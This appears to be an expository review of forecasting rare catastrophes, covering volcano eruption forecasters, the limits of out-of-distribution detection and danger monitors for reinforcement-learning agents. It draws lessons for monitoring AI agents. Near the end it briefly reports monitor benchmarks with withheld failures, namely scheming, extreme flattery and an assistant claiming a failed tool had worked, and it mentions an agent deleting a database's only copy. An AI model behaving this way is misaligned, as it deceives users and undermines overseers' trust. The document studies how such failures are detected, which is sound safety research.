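The developers ran the forecaster live for 18 months from February 2020. Whakaari did not erupt in that time, but the system raised three false alarms because it misclassified shaking from earthquakes elsewhere as volcanic activity. An earthquake swarm 85 kilometres away triggered the first alarm in August 2020, and another earthquake in the same area contributed to the second in September. The third alarm came in March 2021, after three very large earthquakes, two of which were about 900 kilometres from the first earthquake.

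At its earlier rate, the forecaster would have raised about nine false alarms in 18 months, so three was a fairly good result. But no eruption occurred during the trial, so it could not show how many eruptions the system would catch. The trial also revealed a fault that the developers could correct, and that had not been obvious to them from nine years of past data.

The researchers revised the system to remove short bursts of earthquake shaking, put the different measurements on a common scale and retrain immediately after the first eruption in a series. When they reran the 18 months with the revised system, all three false alarms disappeared. This is weak evidence of improvement because they had designed the changes with those alarms in mind.

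The results on past eruptions are more informative. For the period before December 2019, the revised system issued warnings for five of six eruptions, and warnings were in effect 3.8% of the time. The chance of an eruption within 48 hours was 8.1% during a warning and 0.064% otherwise, a 126-fold difference. The developers had withheld data on the December 2019 eruption, and the system issued a warning about 16 hours before it. But a version that gives a continuously changing probability estimated only about a 3% chance of an eruption just before that one happened.

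In the days after the eruption, shaking became very strong, and the experts thought that magma was releasing gas close to the surface. They put the chance of another explosive eruption at 40–60% for each day from 11 to 14 December, but none came. The automatic system never put the chance of an eruption within 48 hours above 4%. Its estimate was closer to what happened, but this may have been luck, because the system showed no sign of responding to the strong shaking.

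Each revision also means starting a new live record, a drawback these numbers don't reflect. The 18-month trial tested the old version. If the volcano erupts only every few years, a developer who keeps improving the system may never learn how well any version works.

### Can one volcano's signs warn of another's eruption?

Whakaari had several recorded eruptions to learn from, but many volcanoes have one or none, so the people monitoring them would have to rely on signs learned elsewhere. *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption are transferable* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2022) looks for such signs in the tremor before 18 eruptions at six volcanoes in New Zealand, Alaska and Russia.

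One candidate precursor was an oscillation in the tremor that repeated every 75 minutes. It was strong in the days before six of the eruptions, but Ardid and colleagues discarded it because it was also common when the volcanoes were quiet.

The ratio of medium-frequency to high-frequency tremor was a better candidate. At Whakaari, it typically peaked two to four days before an eruption. The pattern before the 2019 eruption matched those before the volcano's other four eruptive periods more closely than it matched 90% of quiet periods.

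Ardid and colleagues suggest a physical explanation. Minerals or clay seal the upper part of the vent, so less gas escapes and high-frequency shaking at the surface decreases. Gas keeps arriving from below, and the pressure rises until the seal breaks. A volcano can therefore become more dangerous while its surface activity declines.

If this explanation is right, the sign should work at other volcanoes where gas builds up under a seal, and less well elsewhere. The results broadly fit this prediction. The ratio was moderately useful across Whakaari, Ruapehu and Tongariro, three New Zealand volcanoes with steam-driven eruptions. When the researchers combined Whakaari with volcanoes that erupt fresh magma, the ratio was not clearly better than patterns taken at random from quiet periods.

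A larger study, *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a computer trained on some volcanoes could warn of eruptions at others. The data covered 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes, with a combined total of about 73 years of recordings. Eleven of the volcanoes had only one recorded eruption, so a system trained on one of them alone would have had no other eruption to be tested on.

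The method resembles the Whakaari forecaster. It uses one seismometer per volcano, calculates more than 700 properties of each measurement over the previous 48 hours and combines the votes of up to 200 decision trees. The important difference is that the researchers tested it on each volcano in turn, after setting aside all of that volcano's data and using only the others to choose the warning signs and train the trees.

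They did this with all 24 volcanoes together and with two smaller groups, one of nine volcanoes that mainly erupt magma and one of six with steam-driven eruptions. They compared the results with those of a simple alarm based on shaking strength. For three volcanoes with enough eruptions, they also trained a system on the volcano's own record, withholding one eruption at a time. The table gives the AUROC for each.

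| Volcano or group tested | Trained on other volcanoes | Trained on the same volcano | Strength of shaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny, Russia | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Magma group | 0.81 | – | 0.50 |
| Steam group | 0.80 | – | 0.74 |
| All 24 volcanoes | 0.80 | – | 0.58 |

Training on other volcanoes worked about as well as training on the volcano itself. It also beat the simple alarm, even though the researchers gave that alarm an unfair advantage by choosing its best version afterwards and scaling it with each volcano's future readings. An eruption that is new for its own volcano can still resemble eruptions elsewhere. For example, the general system's output rose before Whakaari's 2016 eruption, which models trained only on Whakaari had trouble forecasting.

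A system with an AUROC of 0.80 is still far from a reliable alarm. The two-day periods before the 41 eruptions add up to 82 days at most, or 0.3% of the recordings. A system with this AUROC could, for example, detect 64% of those days with a false-alarm rate of 20%. It would then be under alarm for about 5,400 days, of which only about 52 would fall in the two days before an eruption. Ardid and colleagues describe their system's ability to tell eruptions from other unrest as modest, and say it would be premature to call the system good enough for operational use.

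The system's performance on unseen volcanoes also depended on how many volcanoes it had learned from. With only one or two, its AUROC ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so it was sometimes worse than guessing. It improved with more volcanoes, then levelled off at around 0.8 with roughly 8 to 12. This suggests that a few examples from elsewhere may be useless, but that a system can learn most of what this method can teach it from about a dozen varied ones. Adding more volcanoes of the same kinds is unlikely to fix the remaining errors.

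### What the volcanoes have in common

Ardid and colleagues explain the transfer by ergodicity, which here means that observing many volcanoes for a short time can stand in for observing one volcano for a very long time. If a volcano erupts once a century, recording ten eruptions would take about a thousand years, but ten similar volcanoes may produce that many much sooner.

This works only if the volcanoes are similar in the ways that matter, which their shared physics gives us reason to expect. Volcanoes differ in shape and history, but in all of them moving magma, water and gas shake the surrounding rock, and trapped gas builds up pressure. The system puts each volcano's measurements on a common scale, so it can detect a change in the pattern of shaking even where the seismometer is further from the vent.

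Ardid and colleagues offer no physical explanation for some of the signs the system uses, and they accept that some of these could be coincidences. The unexplained signs include high-frequency shaking that rose and fell every 40 minutes and every three hours. This shaking was stronger before the eruptions of Mount St Helens in 2004 and Semisopochnoi in 2019, and also before the 2006 eruption of Augustine, which the system had not seen. The successful test on withheld volcanoes makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the whole result, but it does not identify the mechanism.

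Developers could use the volcanologists' method to test whether warnings carry over to a new AI agent, by training a monitor on the failures of many agents and trying it on one they had withheld. But they have much less reason than volcanologists to assume that different agents fail through the same mechanism, or that a new kind of failure must cause a measurable change first.

The cases where the volcano system struggled show how a new volcano can differ from those in the training data. At Copahue, the system's output stayed high between eruptions only weeks apart, while the output of a system trained on Copahue itself fell. The researchers suspect this happened because Copahue's eruptions were minor and the first system had learned from much larger ones. That system still had an AUROC of 0.93 at Copahue, so it ranked dangerous periods well but gave a poor indication of when the danger had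 passed.

The system gave no clear warning of the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which began with lava coming out of a crack in the ground. It responded better to the explosions that followed, which were the kind of eruption it had been trained on. It also used only the previous 48 hours of data, which may be too short a period to detect magma slowly forcing open a new path.

The system completely missed the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle in Chile. The recordings began only 20 days earlier, so the system had little data on normal shaking there, and the seismometer was ten kilometres from the crater. The researchers also cannot rule out that this eruption had different precursors. A monitor does not need data from earlier eruptions at a new volcano, but it may still need a long record of the volcano when it is quiet.

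At Ontake the system gave high scores before the deadly 2014 eruption, but also for long periods when nothing happened. An observatory using it would have had trouble telling that warning from the many false ones.

All these results come from past eruptions, and Ardid and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on a withheld volcano is less rigorous than forecasting that volcano's future. A prospective test of another approach is under way at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano in the north-east Pacific. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) describes a model based on the physics of how materials fail rather than on signs learned from many eruptions. Researchers had previously tried the model only on past volcanic data, but they are now running it on live measurements and will release all the results after the next eruption.

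## Can detectors of unfamiliar inputs recognise unfamiliar danger?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs no examples of failure, whereas the system that applied what it learned at one volcano to another still had to learn from past eruptions. Developers collect ordinary inputs and score each new input by how much it differs from them. A monitor using this score could in principle warn of a failure that nobody has imagined, as long as something about the situation looks new.

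Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make this case for language models, arguing that developers should model what is safe because listing known threats leaves them in an endless race with attackers. Their detector learned only from safe English text, but it worked in more than 14 languages, and its false-alarm rate was up to 40 times lower than that of specialised safety models. However, the 18 benchmarks covered known kinds of harm, such as hate speech and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The developers could have had these in mind when they designed the detector, which would not be true of a new kind of failure.

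### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

Many detectors use the confidence of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. The classifier gives each class a number, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the numbers for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 0.94. If they are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.41. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the highest probability as a simple score, where a low value is a sign of an error or an unfamiliar input.

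Other detectors measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes from an input before it chooses a class. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, give the formula for the most common version, the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with features z, the distance to class c is

d(z, c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

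and the score is the distance to the nearest class. Here μ_c is the average of the training examples in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how far they vary together.

Suppose a single class is centred on (0, 0) and has two unrelated features with variances 9 and 1. The formula becomes z₁²/9 + z₂². An input at (6, 0) scores 4, while an input at (0, 3) scores 9, although it is half as far from the centre. Training examples vary more in the first feature, so a difference there adds less to the score.

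The remaining family of detectors uses a generative model to estimate the probability density of each input and raises an alarm when the density is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that this method can fail. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images. The paper suggests that the models had captured low-level statistics of the images rather than what the images showed.

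### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures have no simple fix. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart, so it may never learn the features that would separate them from anything else. They trained a classifier that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck fit a dog almost as well, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

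Confidence scores fail for a different reason. A classifier can have low confidence in a familiar photograph because it shows two objects. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier can also have high confidence in something new, and images of striped textures received as much confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

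They then tested how far larger models, one of the usual remedies, could help. They trained a linear classifier on the models' features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't be trained on the unfamiliar images, so this classifier gives a rough upper limit on what any score using those features could achieve. Even with features from the largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0 on a difficult set of new classes. The limit is rough because a more flexible classifier might have done better.

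Actual detectors fell well below the limit, largely because they used every feature when only some were relevant. On four smaller models, keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing those features required the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others. This is probably the most discouraging of the experiments for someone preparing for a first catastrophe, because although the features may contain the information needed to detect it, finding that information takes an example of the catastrophe.

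Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as the warning. The models should agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that with enough familiar data, the disagreement disappears even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, which used a statistical approximation of an ensemble, detection got worse as the training set grew.

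Developers can also train the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. This improved detection of most sets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding an explicit class for "anything else" also helped with only some new classes. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else, correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

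Li and colleagues show that density models, which seem to avoid these problems, can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when they fit familiar data better. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same low density, though an input at 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. This model's AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar inputs badly, but it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Nobody could know to move the model left without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs were.

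The argument is strongest against detectors that use only a classifier's final features or its confidence. Krumpl and colleagues combine features from early and late layers of the network, since early layers may keep information that later ones discard. On video from keyhole surgery, their method had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, both methods scored 0.90. So a detector can recover some of the missing information without examples of unfamiliar inputs, but how much depends on the data.

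### Near and far shifts

Researchers call a shift "far" when the new inputs look very different from the training data and "near" when they are similar. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results on both for a recent detector that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when 5% of familiar images raise a false alarm.

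| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Shift | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, a hand-picked set of difficult images | Near | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Surface textures | Far | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.84 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 1.00 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.92 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 1.00 | 0% |

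At this threshold the detector misses most of the unfamiliar images, even though its AUROC of 0.84 looks respectable. *DUO* (2026), a generative approach, does no better. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and averaged 0.835 on near shifts in November 2026, compared with 0.794 for the next-best method. None of these tests measures lead time, because the images don't form a sequence.

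Near sets are harder to detect than far ones partly by definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard benchmark classes its ImageNet sets as near or far according to how hard they are to detect. The results may also be too favourable for models trained on images from across the internet, since their training data probably included images similar to most of the test images.

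Mistakes in a test can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers had labelled one class as unfamiliar, but they had fitted the detector to data that included it. With that class properly removed, the detector scored 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign of the same mistake, so the mistake does not explain the weak results on near shifts.

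Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on photographs, industrial inspection images and medical images. One detector, which used the classifier's highest probability, had an average AUROC of 0.81 on photographs, 0.73 on industrial images and 0.58 on medical ones. On surgical videos it scored 0.40, so it tended to rate unfamiliar images as more ordinary than familiar ones. A developer who chose a detector for its results on photographs could easily have picked one that did worse than chance during surgery. Krumpl and colleagues' own detector was much more consistent, scoring 0.90 on photographs, 0.97 on industrial images and 0.95 on medical ones. They also found that some confidence-based detectors did worse on extreme shifts, so a more unusual input isn't always easier to detect.

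### The invisible gorilla

A detector can also work better when an unfamiliar object resembles what the classifier was trained to examine. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, named this effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. They trained a network to classify skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, and tested detectors on images with ink marks on the skin. A detector using Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

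To rule out other differences between the images as the cause, the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of them, and the effect remained. They also added small squares to chest X-rays. The detector found bright squares more easily when the hearts in the training images were bright, and dark squares more easily after they darkened the hearts.

Anthony and colleagues found the effect in most of the 40 detectors they tested. When the colour no longer resembled the lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 0.071 for detectors based on features and 0.015 for those based on confidence. The two-feature example above suggests why. If colour varies a lot among the training images, the Mahalanobis distance discounts even an extreme change in colour. The features most sensitive to colour did tend to have high variance, and removing them narrowed the gap. But identifying those features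 required labelled images of unfamiliar colour charts. Varying the colours during training, which needs no such images, gave inconsistent results.

Purple ink marks reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink marks by 9. The drop in accuracy was only weakly related to how easily the detector found each colour, so the detector could not be relied on to catch the marks that reduced accuracy most.

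### Why no detector works for everything

Experiments cannot rule out that someone will invent a much better detector. Mathematicians have studied what any detector could achieve with unlimited familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in several settings no method can reliably approach the lowest possible error, though they note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

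If the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar, some errors are unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that the problem is not always solvable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

Suppose, as a simple case, that every training input is a number between 0 and 1. More data makes the gaps between these numbers smaller but never closes them. The numbers in the gaps may be familiar inputs that are missing from the data only by chance, or they may be unfamiliar inputs. The training data fit both possibilities equally well. A detector that rejects inputs in the gaps raises constant false alarms if they are familiar, and one that accepts them fails if they are unfamiliar.

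So without some limit on what unfamiliar data may look like, no detector works for all of it. Detectors may still work on the unfamiliar data that actually turn up. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and popular benchmarks have convenient properties. But nobody can check in advance whether an unprecedented catastrophe will have those properties too.

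### Drift or contamination?

Familiar data also change over time. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that detectors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate had a rate of 19.4% on new data of the same kind. Recalibrating on recent inputs is difficult because they are unlabelled and may include the outliers that the detector should catch. Balachandran proves a limit on how well any such recalibration can work.

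The theorem compares two worlds. In the first, there are no outliers, but familiar inputs have drifted so that more of them get high scores. In the second, familiar inputs have not changed, but a share p of all inputs are outliers. Two assumptions make the worlds indistinguishable. The detector has no labels for recent inputs, and the outliers have exactly the same distribution of scores as the most unusual familiar inputs, those in the top share a of scores before any drift. The operator also requires a false-alarm rate of at most a, even in the first world.

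With 10,000 inputs, a false-alarm limit of 5% and contamination of 10%, the contaminated world has 9,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 outliers. The top 5% of familiar inputs (450) have the same distribution of scores as the outliers, so there are 1,450 high-scoring inputs in total. In the drifted world, all 10,000 inputs are familiar, so the limit allows 500 alarms. Since the scores look the same in both worlds, the detector can raise no more than 500 alarms in either. Even if every alarm falls on a high-scoring input, the detector catches an expected 500/1,450, or about 34%, of the outliers.

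The same reasoning gives the general ceiling on the detection rate:

a / (p + a(1 − p)).

The denominator is the share of inputs with high scores, which includes all the outliers and a fraction *a* of the other inputs. This ceiling would not apply to a detector with labels, which could catch all 1,000 outliers while raising 450 false alarms, or 5% of the 9,000 familiar inputs.

| Contamination | Ceiling with a 10% false-alarm limit | Ceiling with a 5% false-alarm limit |
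|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% |
| 5% | 69% | 51% |
| 10% | 53% | 34% |

When outliers are very rare, the ceiling depends mainly on the false-alarm rate the operator allows. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, allowing false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs puts the ceiling at 99.8%, but nearly every alarm is false. If the operator allows false alarms on only one familiar input in 10,000, so that alarms are worth checking, the ceiling falls to about 50%.

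The ceiling applies in the worst case, when outliers look exactly like unusual familiar inputs. Many outliers are easier to detect. Balachandran also built a recalibration method and tested it on 1,695 cases with substantial drift and contamination of up to 10%. It kept the false-alarm rate below a 10% limit in every case, and its median detection rate was about 67% of what a detector with labelled data achieved. That is close to the 69% ceiling for 5% contamination, but this does not show that the method is nearly optimal, because the outliers in the tests were easier to detect than those in the theorem.

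A detector that learns from its own alarms can perform worse. Some detectors add the inputs they flag to a collection of unfamiliar examples and compare later inputs with it. If a few familiar inputs are added by mistake, similar ones start to look unfamiliar and are added too. When outliers were rare and came in bursts, familiar inputs made up more than 90% of the collection, and the AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for a detector that did not update. Balachandran compared every candidate with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs, which kept the collection mostly free of them but did not improve detection.

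### What added assumptions can guarantee

The impossibility results also help identify when detection is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a detector can succeed if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from all familiar ones. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the range of familiar inputs.

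This can take a very large number of examples. If one feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the known distance is 0.1, ten examples, one in each tenth of the range, are enough to eliminate false alarms. With ten such features, and distance measured by the largest difference in any one of them, the same approach needs an example in each of 10 billion cells. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probabilities of one kind change smoothly from place to place. But guaranteeing that a fixed number of examples will be enough also requires a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread.

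A detector for a language model may need fewer examples than the model's number of features suggests. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) observe that similar inputs tend to activate the same small group of features. They prove that, if this holds, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of that group and only logarithmically with the total number of features.

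A guarantee about false alarms is much easier to get. Suppose a developer sets aside 999 familiar inputs and raises an alarm whenever a new input's score ranks among the highest 50 of the 1,000. If the new input is familiar and comes from the same source, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, even one assigned at random, so it guarantees nothing about detection.

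Every guarantee about detection depends on an assumption about inputs nobody has collected. Engineers may have good reasons to believe such an assumption in a factory with fixed cameras and a known range of products. It would be much harder to defend for a general-purpose agent, which can encounter almost anything people put on a computer.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be an imperfect monitor for catastrophe. The table shows what it would do in four situations.

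| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An agent deletes a temporary file. No alarm, correctly. | An agent uses a routine delete command on the only copy of a database. No alarm, so the monitor misses the failure. |
| Unfamiliar | A user asks an ordinary question in a language absent from the training data. False alarm. | An attacker uses a new trick to take control of an agent. Correct alarm. |

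*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the two errors in this table for classifiers. Some inputs lie outside the training data but the classifier handles them correctly, so a good OOD detector rejects them unnecessarily. Others closely resemble the training data, so the detector accepts them, but the classifier gets them wrong. If "unfamiliar" means only "belongs to a new class", the unnecessary rejections disappear, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it does not have. This exception does not apply to agents, because they often cope well with situations that are new to them.

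Familiar inputs can lead to disaster because harm depends on the surrounding system as well as on the command. The delete command at PocketOS would have been routine in a test environment that held nothing valuable, so a better unfamiliarity score would not help in a case like this.

A single score also reveals little about the kind of change that has occurred. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on altered and unfamiliar images. Flipped photographs and photographs altered to fool the classifier both scored close to ordinary ones, although they call for very different responses. The researchers also proved that, under mild conditions, different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Their own method distinguishes kinds of shift better because it records several measurements of each input.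 Deciding which shifts are dangerous still requires knowing their consequences.

Some evidence suggests that detecting unfamiliar inputs can usefully supplement a monitor that looks for danger directly. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained classifiers to recognise unsafe conversations but withheld seven kinds of failure from the training data, including scheming and extreme flattery. In another of the seven, a software tool returned an error and the assistant told the user that the tool had worked. Tools had always worked in the training data, so the classifier treated the conversation as safe, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flagged the unfamiliar error.

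Feng and colleagues raised the average detection rate from 39% to 45% by adding two out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. This was a bigger improvement than they got from a classifier 20 times larger, but the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures. They set the alarm threshold using familiar kinds of safe conversation, so the low false-alarm rate does not cover harmless conversations that are unfamiliar. They measured false alarms on unfamiliar conversations separately by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

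Chen and colleagues compared detectors that had learned only from safe data with a classifier that had also learned from unsafe examples. On five fairly large language models, their two detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had 0.84 to 0.91, and the classifier had 0.97 to 0.99. In this test, unfamiliarity was a good but clearly inferior substitute for examples of danger. The classifier would have less of an advantage in predicting a first catastrophe, because developers would have no examples of the new failure to train it on.

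Feng and colleagues suggest that developers review unusual inputs and add the harmless ones to the training data, so that similar inputs stop raising alarms. This is reasonable when a reviewer can tell that an input was harmless. But an agent's danger may lie in a sequence of actions that are each familiar, which is one reason researchers have also begun to apply out-of-distribution scores to agents' whole trajectories.

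## Do danger monitors for game-playing agents and robots warn in time?

Games and simulated robots are convenient for testing danger monitors because an agent can fail thousands of times without causing real harm. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust to the rewards that follow. Early monitors learned from the agent's own past catastrophes, while several recent ones learn only from ordinary or successful runs.

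### Learning fear from past catastrophes

An agent that learns from a limited store of recent experience can forget a danger after learning to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, using a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent soon learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it came to climb at every step, whatever its position, and fell again.

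Their solution, first released in 2016, adds a second network, called a fear model, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the k states before it go into a permanent collection of dangerous states, and the earlier states of that run go into a collection of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each collection. If its output for a state is F, the agent treats reaching that state as worth λF less, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, with k set to 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

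Five steps of warning were not always enough. In Cart-Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, some agents with a short k kept having catastrophes. Their fear models signalled danger for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to correct course. In the better runs, the fear model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from certain danger. Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20. The benefit also varied between games. On the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored more points but lost lives about as often as those without one.

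The fear model is trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, so its output overstates the risk when dangerous states are rare. An output of 0.9 means the state looks nine times more typical of the dangerous states than of the safe ones. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, the actual probability of a catastrophe is then about 0.9%. This matters little when the output only adjusts an agent's rewards during training, but it would mislead an operator who read the output as a forecast.

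Unnecessary fear can also lower the agent's reward, and Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best strategy enters dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With λ = 40, the value in the hill game, the same ε gives a limit of 0.8, which rules out very little because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway.

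The fear model cannot warn of a first catastrophe, because until one happens it has no dangerous states to learn from.

### Known dangers in new places

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents that have learned about a danger can avoid it somewhere new. Their first environment was a grid of 25 squares, one containing lava and one containing the goal. Stepping on the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still walked into lava on new ones. The standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 layouts.

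Two changes made catastrophes much rarer, even with very few training layouts. One was to average the estimates of nine separately trained networks before choosing a move. The other was to add a blocker, a classifier trained on the catastrophes during training, which blocked moves it classified as too dangerous. With more than 100 training layouts, however, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than standard agents, probably because it blocked too many safe moves.

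Neither averaging nor voting helped much in CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Combining the five agents' choices reduced catastrophes slightly with 10 training levels and made no significant difference with more. In CoinRun the agent falls into the lava a few steps after a mistaken jump, whereas in the grid the lava is always one move away from the mistake.

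The researchers then used the five agents as a monitor instead. Each agent estimates its future reward from the current position. The monitor combined the average of these estimates with their standard deviation, a measure of how much the agents disagreed, and called for human help when the result passed a threshold. On 1,000 new levels, disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead when the agents had trained on 10 levels. It helped less at ten steps ahead. It also helped less when the agents had trained on more levels, which fits the previous section's finding that disagreement tends to disappear as training data grows.

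In this game, a warning one step before the agent hits the lava comes too late to prevent the fall, because the agent cannot change course in mid-air. A useful monitor would have to recognise a bad jump before take-off, but predictions were much less accurate over the longer window.

### Nine disturbances on one lunar lander

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not need data from earlier catastrophes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight of these detectors on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt, and chooses which engine to fire, if any. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine disturbances. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the disturbance began at step 166.

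Some of the detectors measure how unusual the current state is, using Mahalanobis distance or estimated density. Others predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action, then score the error. One computes statistics over a moving window, another adds up small deviations over time, and another measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart.

For each disturbance, the table gives the AUROC and average alarm delay of the detector with the highest AUROC, then the same two figures for the fastest detector. AUROC here compares a detector's scores during the disturbance with its scores at the same steps of a normal flight. A detector that never raises an alarm gets the maximum delay of 334 steps.

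| Disturbance | Highest AUROC | Delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest delay (steps) | AUROC of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Some readings drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Readings jump to a new range | 0.997 | 0 | 0 | 0.981 |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 45 | 32 | 0.889 |
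| Every movement becomes larger | 0.927 | 297 | 27 | 0.899 |
| Movements gradually become larger | 0.869 | 326 | 81 | 0.799 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 | 73 | 0.533 |
| Movements change only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 | 0.470 |

The detectors caught obviously corrupted readings almost at once. They had much more trouble with readings that looked normal but arrived late, and with a fault that appeared only when the agent fired one engine, and no detector worked well on everything.

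A high AUROC often came with a late alarm. The detector that predicts the next state had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the largest error it made on normal flights held out for calibration. AUROC measures only whether disturbed flights score higher than normal ones at the same step. They usually did, but not by enough to pass that threshold.

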